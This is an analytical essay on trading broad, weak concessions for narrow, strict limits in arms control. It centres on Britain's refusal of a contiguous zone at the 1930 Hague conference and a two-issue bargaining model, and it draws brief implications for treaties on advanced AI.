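# Trading a broad, weak concession for a narrow, strict limit in arms control, and what it implies for treaties on advanced AI

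## What the bargain is and the terms it needs

Governments negotiating an arms treaty rarely want the same things from it. If one government cares most about a single strict limit and is fairly flexible about the rest, it can offer the other side a broad but weak concession in exchange for that limit. Scholars of negotiation have no settled name for this trade and discuss it under terms such as issue linkage, logrolling and package deals.

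The Sinai peninsula is an example. Israel captured it from Egypt in 1967, and no border through it could satisfy both governments. In *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators*, the negotiation scholar James Sebenius explains that Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so Sinai returned to Egyptian sovereignty and Egypt accepted a demilitarised zone there. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, similarly writes that Anwar Sadat wanted Egyptian sovereignty over Sinai restored, while Menachem Begin wanted Egypt permanently out of the Arab military front against Israel.

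The example isn't a perfect fit, because Egypt had a strong title to the land. The title was incomplete only in that Egypt could not station its army wherever it liked, which was the restriction Israel cared about.

People who think about treaties on advanced AI often reason from arms control, so this trade is relevant to them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), proposes that states share AI's benefits broadly, regulate the most capable systems at home, and jointly refuse to supply essential inputs to states that don't join. Critics whom Hatz cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. That breadth makes it hard to define the narrow limit this kind of bargain needs.

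### The parts of the bargain

The *core limit* is the narrow, strict restriction that a party most wants from the agreement, which for Israel was the demilitarised zone. The *periphery* is the wider range of matters that it cares about less and can concede, which for Israel included ownership of the peninsula. Egypt had the opposite priorities, and without that difference there would have been little to trade.

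*Issue weight* puts a number on such priorities: it is the share of a party's total possible gain that depends on one issue. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Israel would score 100 points for getting everything it wanted in Sinai, 80 of them for keeping Egyptian armour away from the border and 20 for holding the land. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. With two issues, a party's payoff from an agreement is

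w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and each x runs from 0, for losing the issue entirely, to 1, for winning it entirely. The sum assumes that the result on one issue doesn't change what the other is worth, and in arms control that is often false.

The *no-deal payoff* is what a party expects if the talks fail, and therefore the least it will accept from an agreement. Suppose Israel expected 60 points from staying where it was, since it held the land and the buffer but still faced a hostile Egypt. It would then accept an agreement worth 80 that gave it the zone without the land, but reject one worth 20 that gave it the land without the zone.

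*Issue linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, defines it as the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement. Linkage is commonly thought to make agreement more likely and to give states a reason to stay committed afterwards. But Poast found that the support for both claims consisted only of some suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests, and Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, notes that the first claim has prominent sceptics.

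Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that adding an issue to a negotiation can create room for an agreement that benefits everyone. It can also let a powerful party extract a one-sided gain, or destroy room for agreement that already existed.

A *package* is a set of issues that the parties settle together, so that none of them can accept one part and refuse the rest. Jepsen's *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* takes its title from the diplomats' formula for this and applies it to the climate negotiations, where states bargain over emissions, adaptation, finance and technology transfer at the same time. Optimists like packages because they allow trades, but Jepsen reports that pessimists think they give each party a reason to hide information, keep reopening issues and hold up the whole negotiation until it gets what it wants.

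This kind of exchange is called *logrolling*, which Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, defines as each party conceding on its low-priority issues in exchange for concessions on issues that matter more to it. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of bargaining in the European Union, uses the word more narrowly to mean trading support across separate agreements, as when one party votes for another's proposal today in return for its vote next month. The study argues that only trades between issues inside a single agreement are reliable.

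Its reasons also apply to treaties. When governments vote on two agreements separately, little stops a government that has already won the first from voting against the second. Dividing responsibility among ministries makes such trades harder still, because an agriculture minister gains nothing from backing a bad farm agreement so that a colleague can win on another issue. One EU negotiator called promised political support a currency "which is easily devalued". *Levels of Linkage* found that, across 70 EU agreements, trades within agreements, rather than across them, explained when states reached consensus.

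The EU's Services Directive, negotiated between 2004 and 2006, is an example of such a trade. States that wanted freer trade in services gave way on the legal principle behind the liberalisation. The more protectionist states let the European Commission screen their national laws for obstacles to that trade. Both concessions were in one text, so each side had a reason to vote for all of it. A state that wants a core limit should probably insist that the limit and the concession also be in one treaty.

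### Scope and strength

Scope and strength are separate measures of a treaty, though it is easy to call a treaty strong when one means that it covers a lot. *Scope* is which places, weapons, activities and states an obligation covers. *Strength* is how much the obligation forbids within that scope, and how well other parties can check that a state is complying. A promise by every government to use some technology responsibly has enormous scope and hardly any strength. A ban on one type of missile within fifty kilometres of a border, with inspectors on the spot, is much narrower but also much stronger.

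Rights can also be broad but weak, since a state may receive powers over a large area and still be able to do very little there.

The core limit is narrow and strict, while the concession is broad and weak. So a party can give away far more than it gets, measured by area or number of activities, and still benefit overall. But a party sometimes ends up worse off because the concession becomes stronger than it expected.

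A convention that Britain and the United States signed in 1924, during Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, shows how much checking adds to a limit's strength. British ships gained the right to carry sealed alcohol through American waters and into American ports. In return, Britain would not object if American officers boarded British vessels they suspected of smuggling liquor, up to an hour's sailing from the coast. *End of the Old Order* (2025), a chapter in a history of the law of the sea, explains that the distance was so vague because Britain did not want to endorse a fixed twelve-mile zone that other states could treat as a precedent.

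The vagueness caused problems. In March 1929 the American coastguard chased and sank the schooner *I'm Alone*, a British vessel registered in Canada. Whether the coastguard had first intercepted it within the permitted distance depended on the schooner's position and speed, and accounts of both conflicted. A Canadian legal adviser called the one-hour formula "elastic, vague and unworkable". The case lasted until 1935, and the two commissioners who heard it never settled whether a pursuit could lawfully begin outside territorial waters but inside the treaty's limit.

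### Three forms of the concession

What the party seeking the limit offers in return can look quite different from one treaty to the next:

- Limited rights over a wide area. At The Hague in 1930, Britain could have offered coastal states a contiguous zone, a belt of sea beyond their territorial waters where they would have had a few powers such as customs control, in return for a three-mile limit on the territorial waters themselves.
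- A *carve-out*, meaning an activity or weapon that the parties deliberately leave outside the limit. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left states free to test underground.
- A weak promise by the party that wants the limit. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, while the other members renounced nuclear weapons altogether.

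These concessions carry different risks. A state that receives limited rights will use them, and may later claim more. A carve-out requires nobody to do anything new, but it can lead to *displacement*, the shift of forbidden activity into areas the treaty leaves unrestricted. A party that makes a promise has to keep it later, when it already has the limit it wanted and may have less reason to deliver.

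### Deals that look similar

Two sides can split the difference on a single issue even if their priorities are the same. Egypt and Israel could have drawn a line through the middle of Sinai, but Egypt would have lost half the peninsula, and Israel would still have faced an Egyptian army free to come right up to the line. The better outcome became available only once the negotiators separated who owned the land from who could put troops on it. Pruitt's term *bridging*, which means devising a new option that meets the main interests behind both sides' demands, describes that step well. Logrolling is the exchange that the new option made possible.

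A cash side payment is closer to the bargain, and real settlements often contain both. In the Sinai settlement, for example, both Egypt and Israel wanted the United States as a financier as well as a guarantor. Pruitt calls this kind of payment nonspecific compensation, in which one party gets what it wants and repays the other "in some unrelated coin". Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, treat transfers and issue linkage as separate strategies for getting more countries to cooperate. The difference matters because a carve-out or a grant of rights, unlike a payment, changes what states may do in the field the limit governs, so it can weaken the limit.

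A party may also inflate a demand so that it can drop it later. At one stage of the Sinai talks, Egypt insisted on full reciprocity, so any demilitarised zone, force cuts or early-warning stations in Sinai had to be matched on the Israeli side. JTA's *Egypt's Tough Line on Sinai Seen as Initial Point in Bargaining Process*, a news agency report from the time, said that observers in Israel regarded both sides' positions as mere starting points. A government that withdraws a demand it never cared about has conceded nothing, but outsiders can find it hard to tell when this has happened. Egypt was probably not just bluffing, since the military annex to the 1979 peace treaty did limit Israeli forces in a narrow strip along the border. A fair test of a concession is whether the giver gives up something it would otherwise have kept or pursued, and whether the receiver would give something up to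 get it.

### What a treaty needs before it binds

Agreement among negotiators is an early step in making a treaty. They first adopt a text, which fixes the wording. At a large conference this usually takes a vote, and the 1930 Hague conference required a two-thirds majority. Governments then sign, which normally signals that they intend to join but does not yet bind them to the treaty's terms. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, typically a set number of ratifications.

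A treaty can take years to enter into force. The liquor convention of 1924, which had only two parties, was in force a hundred days after signature. But a multilateral convention on the territorial sea, the belt of coastal water under a state's sovereignty, opened for signature in April 1958 and did not enter into force until September 1964. Such a delay is dangerous for a package, because states may start to exercise the rights they gained as a concession before the limit binds anyone.

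An arms control treaty also needs a way to check compliance. A state that cheats in secret could gain a military advantage before anyone notices, and other states know this when they decide whether to sign. Israel's interest in early-warning stations, which JTA reported, came from this worry. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998), a report for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, treats the monitoring that Egypt and Israel accepted in the Sinai as a precedent for other regions.

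### The Hague conference of 1930

Britain faced the choice about the contiguous zone at a League of Nations conference held at The Hague from 13 March to 12 April 1930. The conference met to codify international law by writing into treaties rules that had rested largely on custom, and it covered three subjects: nationality, the responsibility of states, and territorial waters. It was separate from the conference on German reparations held at The Hague that January, and from the 1930 conference in London, where the naval powers negotiated limits on their warships.

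The delegates dealt only with the law of peacetime. Their work still belongs with arms control, because the width they agreed for territorial waters would have determined how close to a foreign coast a navy could operate. *End of the Old Order* points out that any such width would have applied in war as well. Maurice Gwyer, the government lawyer who led the British delegation, had made the same point to the Cabinet's advisers before he left London. He wrote that British security in wartime depended on sea power, and that "in foreign waters British sea power cannot be exercised".

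## The 1930 Hague conference and the bargain Britain refused

Gwyer had reason to worry about foreign waters, because governments had never agreed how far from shore a state's waters extended. A coastal state had much the same rights in its waters as on land, except that foreign ships could pass through peacefully. By 1900, about twenty states had adopted a width of three nautical miles, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States. The Scandinavian countries claimed four miles, and many states in Latin America and southern Europe claimed six.

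Some states also claimed contiguous zones, because three miles was too narrow a belt for enforcing customs law. Fell (1964), in *Maritime Contiguous Zones*, notes that Britain itself had claimed customs powers out to a hundred leagues, or 300 miles, in the eighteenth century. The United States claimed four leagues, or twelve miles, soon after independence.

### Why Britain wanted three miles and no zone

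Gwyer's advice to the Cabinet, which *End of the Old Order* quotes from the archives, rested on shipping and fishing interests as well as the navy's needs. British merchant ships traded on every sea, so their owners wanted coastal states to control as little of the sea as possible. British trawlers lost fishing grounds whenever a foreign state extended its waters.

A contiguous zone threatened some of the same interests. Officials expected coastal states to demand more if Britain recognised limited powers out to twelve miles. The Admiralty also disliked a zone in which a foreign state could stop ships from interfering with its security, because the Royal Navy often interfered in this way. In 1927 alone, its warships used or threatened force at least twenty times along the coast and rivers of China.

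The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, made the most forceful case. Britain and its dominions owned about a third of the world's shipping, which made them the biggest target for any coastal state that wanted to favour its own fleet. The Board thought rivals would use customs and health powers as a cover for such favouritism. Its example was Germany, which before the First World War ran control stations for emigrants from eastern Europe, officially to keep out cholera. According to the Board, German officials readily found infections among passengers who meant to travel on British ships.

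Britain also had reasons for caution. Gwyer's committee knew that foreign governments could cite Britain's old customs claims against the British position. It feared that an international court would side with John Marshall, the American chief justice who held in 1804 that a nation may act beyond its own territory to protect itself from injury. Britain also didn't want to alienate the United States, which supported the three-mile limit but already enforced its customs laws further out.

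### The concession Britain had already made

The American Tariff Act of 1922 let the coastguard stop and search ships up to twelve miles from shore, and Britain protested whenever the coastguard stopped British ships beyond three miles. The Liquor Convention of 1924 settled this dispute with a limit of one hour's sailing from shore. So Britain had already accepted something like a contiguous zone, though only for the United States and only to stop liquor smuggling.

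The *I'm Alone* case showed how such a concession can grow. The American coastguard pursued the schooner, a suspected smuggler, for two days and sank it some 215 miles from New Orleans. One of the crew drowned. The convention did not mention pursuit, but the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, argued that the right to board was illusory if a smuggler could escape by fleeing further out. Canada and Britain replied that a lawful chase could begin only in territorial waters. The commissioners ordered the United States to apologise and pay Canada $25,000 for the deliberate sinking, but they worked on the assumption that the right to pursue existed.

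Stimson had a point, because a limited right is of little use without some way to enforce it, and the means of enforcement can easily extend beyond the right.

The dispute was still unresolved when the Hague conference met. Finland, with French support, proposed that a state be allowed to begin a pursuit from a contiguous zone. Britain and Canada strongly opposed this, and the committee dropped it.

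Britain's benefit from the trade also ended before America's. By 1935 Prohibition was over, so British ships no longer needed special permission to carry liquor into American ports, but the Americans still had the right to board them on suspicion of unpaid duties.

### The instruction and the three proposals

A League committee had prepared draft rules, known as Bases of Discussion, before the delegates arrived. Three of them dealt with the width of territorial waters and the zone:

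- Basis 3 set the width of territorial waters at three miles.
- Basis 4 allowed a greater width to certain states, which the conference would list by name. They would need to show a historic right or a geographical or economic necessity.
- Basis 5 gave every coastal state a contiguous zone reaching twelve miles from the coast. There it could take the measures necessary to protect its customs and sanitary rules, and to prevent foreign ships from interfering with its security.

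These drafts already contained most of the bargain described in the first section. Basis 3 was Britain's core limit. Basis 5 was a broad but weak concession, adding nine miles of limited control to three miles of sovereignty. Basis 4 was more awkward, because every state on its list would be an exception to the limit Britain wanted.

The Cabinet met on 12 March 1930, the day before the conference opened. Ministers considered whether to insist on a three-mile limit even if the conference failed, and whether to refuse a zone of up to twelve miles for purposes such as stopping liquor smugglers. William Graham, the president of the Board of Trade, argued that it would be better to have no convention than one that allowed wider maritime zones. The Cabinet agreed and told Gwyer to "adhere strongly to principle of three mile limit" and to allow departures only through bilateral agreements with safeguards.

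So the ministers treated the zone as part of the core limit, not as something peripheral they could trade. They also thought Britain would be fairly well off if the talks failed, since it could go on claiming that three miles was the law and it still had a very large navy.

### How the talks failed

The committee on territorial waters started work on 17 March, but it left the width of the waters until last and dealt first with matters such as bays, ports and the passage of ships. At the end of March its German chairman, Göppert, called the more important powers to a private meeting. Gwyer left thinking that agreement was unlikely. France would probably accept four miles for the Scandinavians if there were no other exceptions, but Italy wanted six miles for all purposes.

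The full committee reached the question on 3 April, nine days before the conference ended. The minutes, printed in the League of Nations' *Acts of the Conference for the Codification of International Law* (1930), show that the delegates immediately disagreed about what to discuss first. Poland wanted to begin with the zone, because it thought nobody could judge the width of territorial waters without knowing what powers a state would have beyond them. Vice-Admiral Surie of the Netherlands said he would have to vote against a zone if he didn't yet know the width. The committee rejected the Polish proposal by 15 votes to 8. It then decided by 18 to 14 to continue without a vote on the width, and each delegation stated its position.

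Some of those statements amounted to offers to trade. Chile would accept either six miles without a zone or three miles with one. Finland preferred four miles, but said it could accept three if it got a wide enough zone. Walther Schücking of Germany supported three miles with a zone, hoping the zone would make it easier for other countries to accept three miles.

Gwyer refused, saying that no state was entitled to exercise rights beyond its own sovereignty. His practical objection was that states had very different needs, so a general treaty would have to give all of them powers wide enough for the state that needed the most. Britain would instead negotiate a separate treaty with any country that could show special circumstances, as it had with the United States.

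This offer was real, but weaker than it might seem. The Portuguese delegate, de Magalhães, pointed out that a state that didn't share the need for such a treaty would want compensation for signing one. A treaty with Britain would also cover only British ships, and smugglers could presumably avoid the flag of any country that had signed. Rafael Erich of Finland complained that smugglers off his coast were already misusing flags. W. H. Hancock, the Admiralty's representative in the delegation, reported home that Britain stood "practically alone" in rejecting any general right of control beyond territorial waters.

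By the next meeting, on 5 April, a sub-committee had drafted a twelve-mile zone without waiting for British approval. Britain still had bargaining power, because the zone would have been much less useful if it didn't apply to the British merchant fleet, the world's largest. A Swedish delegate, Sjöborg, warned that smugglers would sail under the flags of countries that stayed out of the convention.

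Jean Spiropoulos of Greece then proposed a full compromise. Three miles would be the general rule, Norway and Sweden would keep four, states with established fishing rights would keep those out to six, and every state would get a zone of twelve miles. He asked the Italian delegate, Amedeo Giannini, what Italy's minimum claims were, but Giannini had nothing to say. Giannini later objected to how others described their concessions, telling the committee, "I want no one to make gifts to me." Calling the extra miles a gift implied that three miles was already the rule, and Italy denied that any such rule existed.

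Giannini ended the meeting by reading out a formula that he said was not his own. It would have let each state fix its territorial waters at any width up to six miles, ending any hope of a common three-mile limit. Yugoslavia formally adopted the formula as a proposal.

On 7 April the American delegate, David Hunter Miller, proposed that the committee give up on a convention and write a report for governments to study, and the committee agreed. J. P. A. François, the Dutch delegate who drafted the League of Nations' *Report of the Second Commission* (1930), wrote that the zone had found supporters but proved "ineffective as the basis for a compromise". He explained that some states feared that limited rights would eventually turn the whole zone into territorial sea.

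The failure also blocked thirteen articles on other subjects, such as the passage of foreign ships, that a sub-committee had already agreed. Several delegations had made concessions in them on the understanding, sometimes unspoken, that the conference would also settle the width. François recorded that most delegations refused to turn these articles into a separate convention. They became an annex to his report.

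### Counting the votes

After the debate Hancock added up the positions:

| Position | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Three miles, no zone | Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Denmark, Greece, India, Irish Free State, Japan, Netherlands, South Africa | 11 |
| Three miles with a zone | Belgium, Chile, Egypt, Estonia, France, Germany, Poland, United States | 8 |
| Four miles, with or without a zone | Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden | 4 |
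| Six miles, with or without a zone | Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Italy, Latvia, Persia, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | 12 |

The British position had the support of 11 of the 35 states, well short of a majority, let alone two-thirds. Gwyer argued that the countries supporting three miles, with or without conditions, owned nearly 80 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage. This didn't help him because each state had one vote, and Giannini reminded him that the British case was worth no more than the Italian one.

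Three miles with a zone looks much better. If everyone in the first two rows supported it, it would start with 19 votes. It would need 24 if these 35 states voted, 26 if 39 did, or 27 if 40 did. *End of the Old Order* gives 40 delegations, but the League of Nations list of members has 39, plus a Soviet party that attended as observers. The four delegations missing from Hancock's count are Austria, Czechoslovakia, Danzig and Mexico. Czechoslovakia had no coast and abstained on the width, though it opposed putting a zone into the general convention.

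The minutes broadly support Hancock's sorting, but some of his entries are firmer than what the delegates said:

- The United States did not mention a zone when its turn came. Hancock was probably right to put it in the second row anyway, because it had earlier proposed an amendment to Basis 5, which de Magalhães understood as asking for a zone of unlimited width.
- Denmark accepted three miles in principle, but wouldn't commit itself until the conference had settled the rules on bays.
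- France's support depended on the zone and also on where the measurement of the three miles would start.
- Chile's support depended entirely on the zone, since it would otherwise take six miles.

The total of 19 votes is also right only if all the states in the first row would have accepted a zone. Hancock thought that about half of them would do so if necessary. Judging by the minutes, he probably meant Greece, which said it was prepared to accept a zone; Japan and the Netherlands, which would accept one for customs and sanitary control; South Africa, which preferred bilateral treaties but was willing to look at a limited zone; the Irish Free State, which recognised that some countries needed one; and Denmark, which wanted to add the protection of young fish to its purposes. If Britain had changed its position, Australia would have changed its position too, because Gwyer spoke for both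 governments. That leaves Canada, China and India. Canada and India would probably have followed Britain.

### Was the refusal a mistake?

Hancock thought that Britain might have found enough votes for a three-mile limit with a zone. Gilbert Gidel, the French delegate and a leading scholar of the law of the sea, argued the same in 1934. By 1950 the Foreign Office agreed, and told the embassy in Washington that its predecessors had made "a capital mistake". *End of the Old Order*, which reports all three judgements, finds it very doubtful that the votes existed. Britain would have needed at least five or six more votes from states that claimed four or six miles, and those claiming six would have lost half their waters.

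How many it needed depends partly on abstentions. Suppose that only votes for and against counted towards the two-thirds. Of the sixteen states in the last two rows of the table, let *s* be the number that switch to supporting the package and *a* the number that abstain. The package then has 19 + *s* votes for it and 16 − *s* − *a* against, and it passes if

19 + *s* ≥ 2(16 − *s* − *a*), or 3*s* + 2*a* ≥ 13.

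Five converts and no abstentions would be enough, as would three converts and two abstentions, or seven abstentions and no converts. But if the rule counted every delegation present, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

The minutes suggest that three more countries might have accepted a three-mile limit with a zone. Finland had said it could. Latvia's Admiral Keyserling said on 5 April that his country could accept less than six miles if its powers in the zone met its security needs, though he didn't say it would go as low as three. Colombia's Francisco José Urrutia said on 7 April that his government favoured a combination of two zones and that he could accept a compromise, but by then Miller had proposed giving up. With those three, Britain would have needed two abstentions. Romania and Uruguay might have abstained, since both wanted six miles but had left their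 positions on the zone open.

Hancock and Gidel had some grounds for their argument, but they treated the zone as a single proposal when the delegates wanted quite different zones.

Latvia wanted a zone for its security. The Netherlands insisted on leaving security out, and Japan, Germany and South Africa also wanted narrower powers. Including security powers might therefore have gained Latvia but lost the other four states, all of which are already counted among the 19. Latvia might not have accepted a zone without those powers, and perhaps others would also have refused, because François recorded that some states would reconsider the width of territorial waters if they couldn't have security powers beyond them. Gwyer thought the French especially were preoccupied with attack from the air.

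Fishing was another obstacle. Basis 5 gave coastal states no fishing rights, and fish were the main reason Portugal wanted six miles. De Magalhães explained that Portugal's continental shelf was very narrow, so fish and foreign trawlers crowded into the same small area. He added that more than 50,000 Portuguese worked in fishing. A customs zone would not have helped them. Britain had a large trawling fleet and insisted that fish conservation was outside the committee's remit.

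The most important weakness in the case for the bargain is probably that Britain and many of the states it needed to win over had similar priorities. Britain could have tolerated a concession on customs, whatever the Board of Trade said. But many of those states cared more about security and fish, which the Admiralty and the trawler owners also cared about, so there was less to trade.

Much of Sweden's coast is so shallow and rocky that ships had to sail more than three miles out. Sjöborg wanted them to be in neutral Swedish waters if there was a war, and limited powers in a zone could not give them that protection. The conference could have let Sweden, Norway and Iceland keep four miles under Basis 4, and gaining their support would have made up for several defections. But France wanted no exceptions beyond Scandinavia, and François noted that the states claiming more than three miles didn't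 want a special position that depended on a treaty. Every exception would also have weakened the common limit that Britain was trying to secure.

The Foreign Office's 1950 verdict is weaker evidence than it sounds. Its letter described the lost bargain as a three-mile limit plus a zone for protecting revenue and fiscal interests. Basis 5 also covered security, the part that worried the Admiralty, so the Foreign Office was regretting the loss of a milder deal than the one in the drafts. It also had a current reason for regret, because it had just decided to accept limited zones in the hope of saving the three-mile limit at a future conference (the United Nations held two, in 1958 and 1960).

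*End of the Old Order* also objects that Gidel's own count found only nine states for three miles without a zone, against Hancock's eleven. This argument seems weaker. Gidel was arguing about three miles with a zone, so the relevant figure is the total for both three-mile positions, and he might have counted the two missing states as supporting three miles with a zone.

The package had a much better chance than Britain's position, which had none. But with only days left, it still needed several states to change their minds at once about a zone whose powers nobody had agreed on. After he got home, Gwyer blamed the shortage of time. He was partly right, since the committee spent more than two weeks on other questions first, but more time would not have met Portugal's demands on fishing.

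### What a won vote would have been worth

Even if the conference had adopted the package, states that disliked it could have declined to ratify it, as Italy might well have done. The draft final clauses, which Spiropoulos read out to reassure the doubters, also let a state ask for revision from 1936 and leave the convention after five years. Britain might therefore have recognised contiguous zones permanently in exchange for a three-mile limit that others could abandon within a few years.

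But refusing the zone did not stop other states from claiming one. China claimed twelve miles in 1931, officially to prevent smuggling, and Poland claimed a six-mile belt for coastal defence in 1932. El Salvador and Persia followed in 1933 and 1934. Britain didn't have to recognise these claims, but it also got nothing in return for them.

The conference also damaged the position Britain was trying to protect. Before April 1930, Britain could say that most maritime nations accepted three miles. Sjöborg had planned to ask the committee outright whether such a rule existed, but he dropped the idea after the delegates stated their positions, saying it was enough for him that about half of them wanted more than three miles. The Belgian jurist Charles de Visscher later wrote that the three-mile limit had been "shattered". When the Cabinet decided that no convention was better than a bad one, it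 seems to have assumed that failure would leave things as they were.

The government was slow to admit this. In June an MP asked which nations had claimed territorial rights beyond three miles, and whether the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, would bring the matter before the League. Henderson replied in writing that the conference had "exhaustively considered" these questions (Hansard, 1930). He referred the MP to what governments had told the League before the conference, and didn't mention that the talks had failed.

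At the Hague conference, Chile and Finland offered to accept a stricter limit in return for limited rights over a wider area, which is good evidence that some governments will make that trade. But the conference does little to show that Britain could have had its treaty, because Britain never made the offer, no one voted on the package, and Hancock's figures record opening positions that the delegates had agreed to treat as provisional.

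## How trading unequal priorities can leave both sides better off

Offering to accept a stricter limit in return for a zone, as Chile did at The Hague, can help both sides, but only if they value the limit and the zone in different proportions. A small model with invented numbers shows why this is so and when the trade stops working.

### A model with two issues

Suppose two governments, A and B, are negotiating over a core limit and a periphery. Each divides 100 points between the two issues. A puts 80 on the core and 20 on the periphery, while B puts 40 on the core and 60 on the periphery. Each gets 40 points if there is no deal. A gets all its core points if the limit applies in full, and B gets all of its core points if there is no limit. So B would lose something by accepting the limit, but it would lose more by giving up the periphery.

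| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 40 |
| Halve both issues | 50 | 50 |
| A gets the core, B gets the periphery | 80 | 60 |
| B gets the core, A gets the periphery | 20 | 40 |
| A gets both | 100 | 0 |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each government 50 points, which is a little better than no deal, but both can do better by trading. If B gives up its half of the core, it loses 20 points and A gains 40. If A gives up its half of the periphery in return, it loses 10 points and B gains 30. Compared with the even split, A gains 30 points and B gains 10.

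In a constant-sum negotiation, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one party can gain only at the other's expense. *PieArena* (2026), a test of how well AI systems negotiate, contrasts this with positive-sum negotiations over several issues, where the total depends on the terms. It counts only gains over what each party would get by walking away. By that measure, in the model, halving both issues creates 20 points and the trade creates 60.

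### Choosing between the possible deals

Many deals would give both governments more than 40 points, so a theory of bargaining needs some way to pick one. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal:

(A's payoff − A's no-deal payoff) × (B's payoff − B's no-deal payoff).

Halving both issues gives 10 × 10 = 100. Giving A the core and B the periphery gives 40 × 20 = 800.

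The trade also beats every deal that divides the issues in some other proportion. Let *x* be A's share of the core and *y* its share of the periphery. A's payoff is then 80*x* + 20*y*, and B's is 40(1 − *x*) + 60(1 − *y*). If A holds some of the periphery while B holds some of the core, they can swap those parts and both gain, so the best deal can't look like that. Two kinds of deal remain:

- A takes a share *x* of the core and none of the periphery. The product is (80*x* − 40)(60 − 40*x*), which climbs from zero at *x* = ½ to 800 at *x* = 1.
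- A takes the whole core and a share *y* of the periphery. The product is (40 + 20*y*)(20 − 60*y*), which drops below 800 as soon as *y* rises above zero.

Multiplying the two payoffs avoids having to compare one government's points with another's. If B scored its payoffs out of 200 instead of 100, every product would double and the same deal would still rank first. If the rule added the payoffs instead, that change of scale could put a different deal first.

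But other reasonable rules give somewhat different deals. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, lists the product of payoffs as one criterion among several. One alternative is to equalise the payoffs. Raiffa also has his own bargaining solution, which *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) extends to several assets. The parties bargain in steps, and each step's agreement becomes the no-deal point for the next. In the simplest version, each party moves halfway towards the best it could get without making the other worse off. A and B would go from 40 each to about 63 and 60, and then to about 72 and 64, where no further joint gain is possible.

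| Rule | A's share of the core | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 100% | 80 | 60 |
| Raiffa's steps | about 90% | about 72 | about 64 |
| Equal payoffs | about 83% | about 67 | about 67 |

Under all three rules, B gets the entire periphery. The rules differ on how much of the core B keeps, which matters a lot if the core is a strict limit. In the model, nine-tenths of a limit is worth nine-tenths as much as the whole, but in practice a ban that exempts a tenth of the weapons might be worth far less than that to A.

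### The general condition

The trade works because the two governments value the core differently relative to the periphery. A values the core four times as much as the periphery (80 to 20), so it would give up as much as 4% of the periphery to gain 1% of the core. B values the core two-thirds as much as the periphery (40 to 60), so it would give up 1% of the core for anything more than two-thirds of 1% of the periphery. Both gain if A gives up between two-thirds of 1% and 4% of the periphery for each 1% of the core it receives.

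If the ratios are equal, no such rate exists. If B also weighted the issues 80 and 20, the payoffs would add up to 100 however the governments divided the issues, so trading a concession on the periphery for one on the core could not leave both better off. Something like this happened in 1930, when Britain and several of the states it needed to win over all cared about security or fishing.

A trade can work even if both governments rank the core first. Suppose B put 60 points on the core and 40 on the periphery. A's ratio of 4 would still be well above B's 1.5. Giving A the whole core would leave B with 40 points, no better than no deal. But if B kept a quarter of the core and the whole periphery, A would get 60 and B would get 55, both more than they would get by halving everything. Similar rankings do make the gains smaller, and may force A to accept a weaker limit.

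### Where the trade breaks down

A party with a good enough alternative will refuse to trade even when the ratios differ. In the original model the full trade gives B 60 points, so B accepts it only if its no-deal payoff is 60 or less. If that payoff were 70, B would have to keep at least a quarter of the core. A could still accept, since it can give up to half the core without doing worse than it would with no deal. If B expected more than 80 points without a deal, no division of the issues would satisfy both of them. If the limit is all or nothing, the talks fail when B expects more than 60.

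A better alternative to a deal also gets B better terms if the two sides reach one. With a no-deal payoff of 50, B would still gain from the full trade, but under the Nash solution it would keep an eighth of the core. A government that wants a strict limit should therefore care about how well the other side could manage without a treaty.

The trade can also fail when the value of one issue depends on the other, which a simple weighted sum ignores. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) generalises such sums to cover issues that affect one another. In an arms treaty, B might use its freedom in the periphery to get around the limit. Suppose this lowers A's payoff from 80 to 80 − *k* when A wins the core and B wins the periphery. A should then refuse the trade if *k* is more than 40, even though its priorities haven't changed.

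One side's concession can also make the other's more valuable. The demilitarised zone in the Sinai was probably worth more to Israel once Egypt had the land back, because Egypt then had less reason to fight.

Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, calls a group of issues preferentially independent if a party's trade-offs within the group don't depend on the outcome of other issues. It then makes sense for specialists to negotiate the group separately. Raiffa suggests that strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces might be separable in this way. That seems doubtful for the Cold War. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly to make up for Soviet strength in conventional forces, so the number it could safely give up depended on how many Soviet tanks it faced.

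### How the idea developed

Carraro and Marchiori credit two works with pioneering the study of issue linkage: Tollison and Willett's *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979) and Sebenius's 1983 article.

Tollison and Willett started from the economic theory of exchange, in which two people who value goods in different proportions can both gain by swapping them. They saw that states could have the same reason to link issues in negotiations. This reason was missing from most of the famous cases of linkage, in which a country dominant in one area had mostly been trying to extend its power into another.

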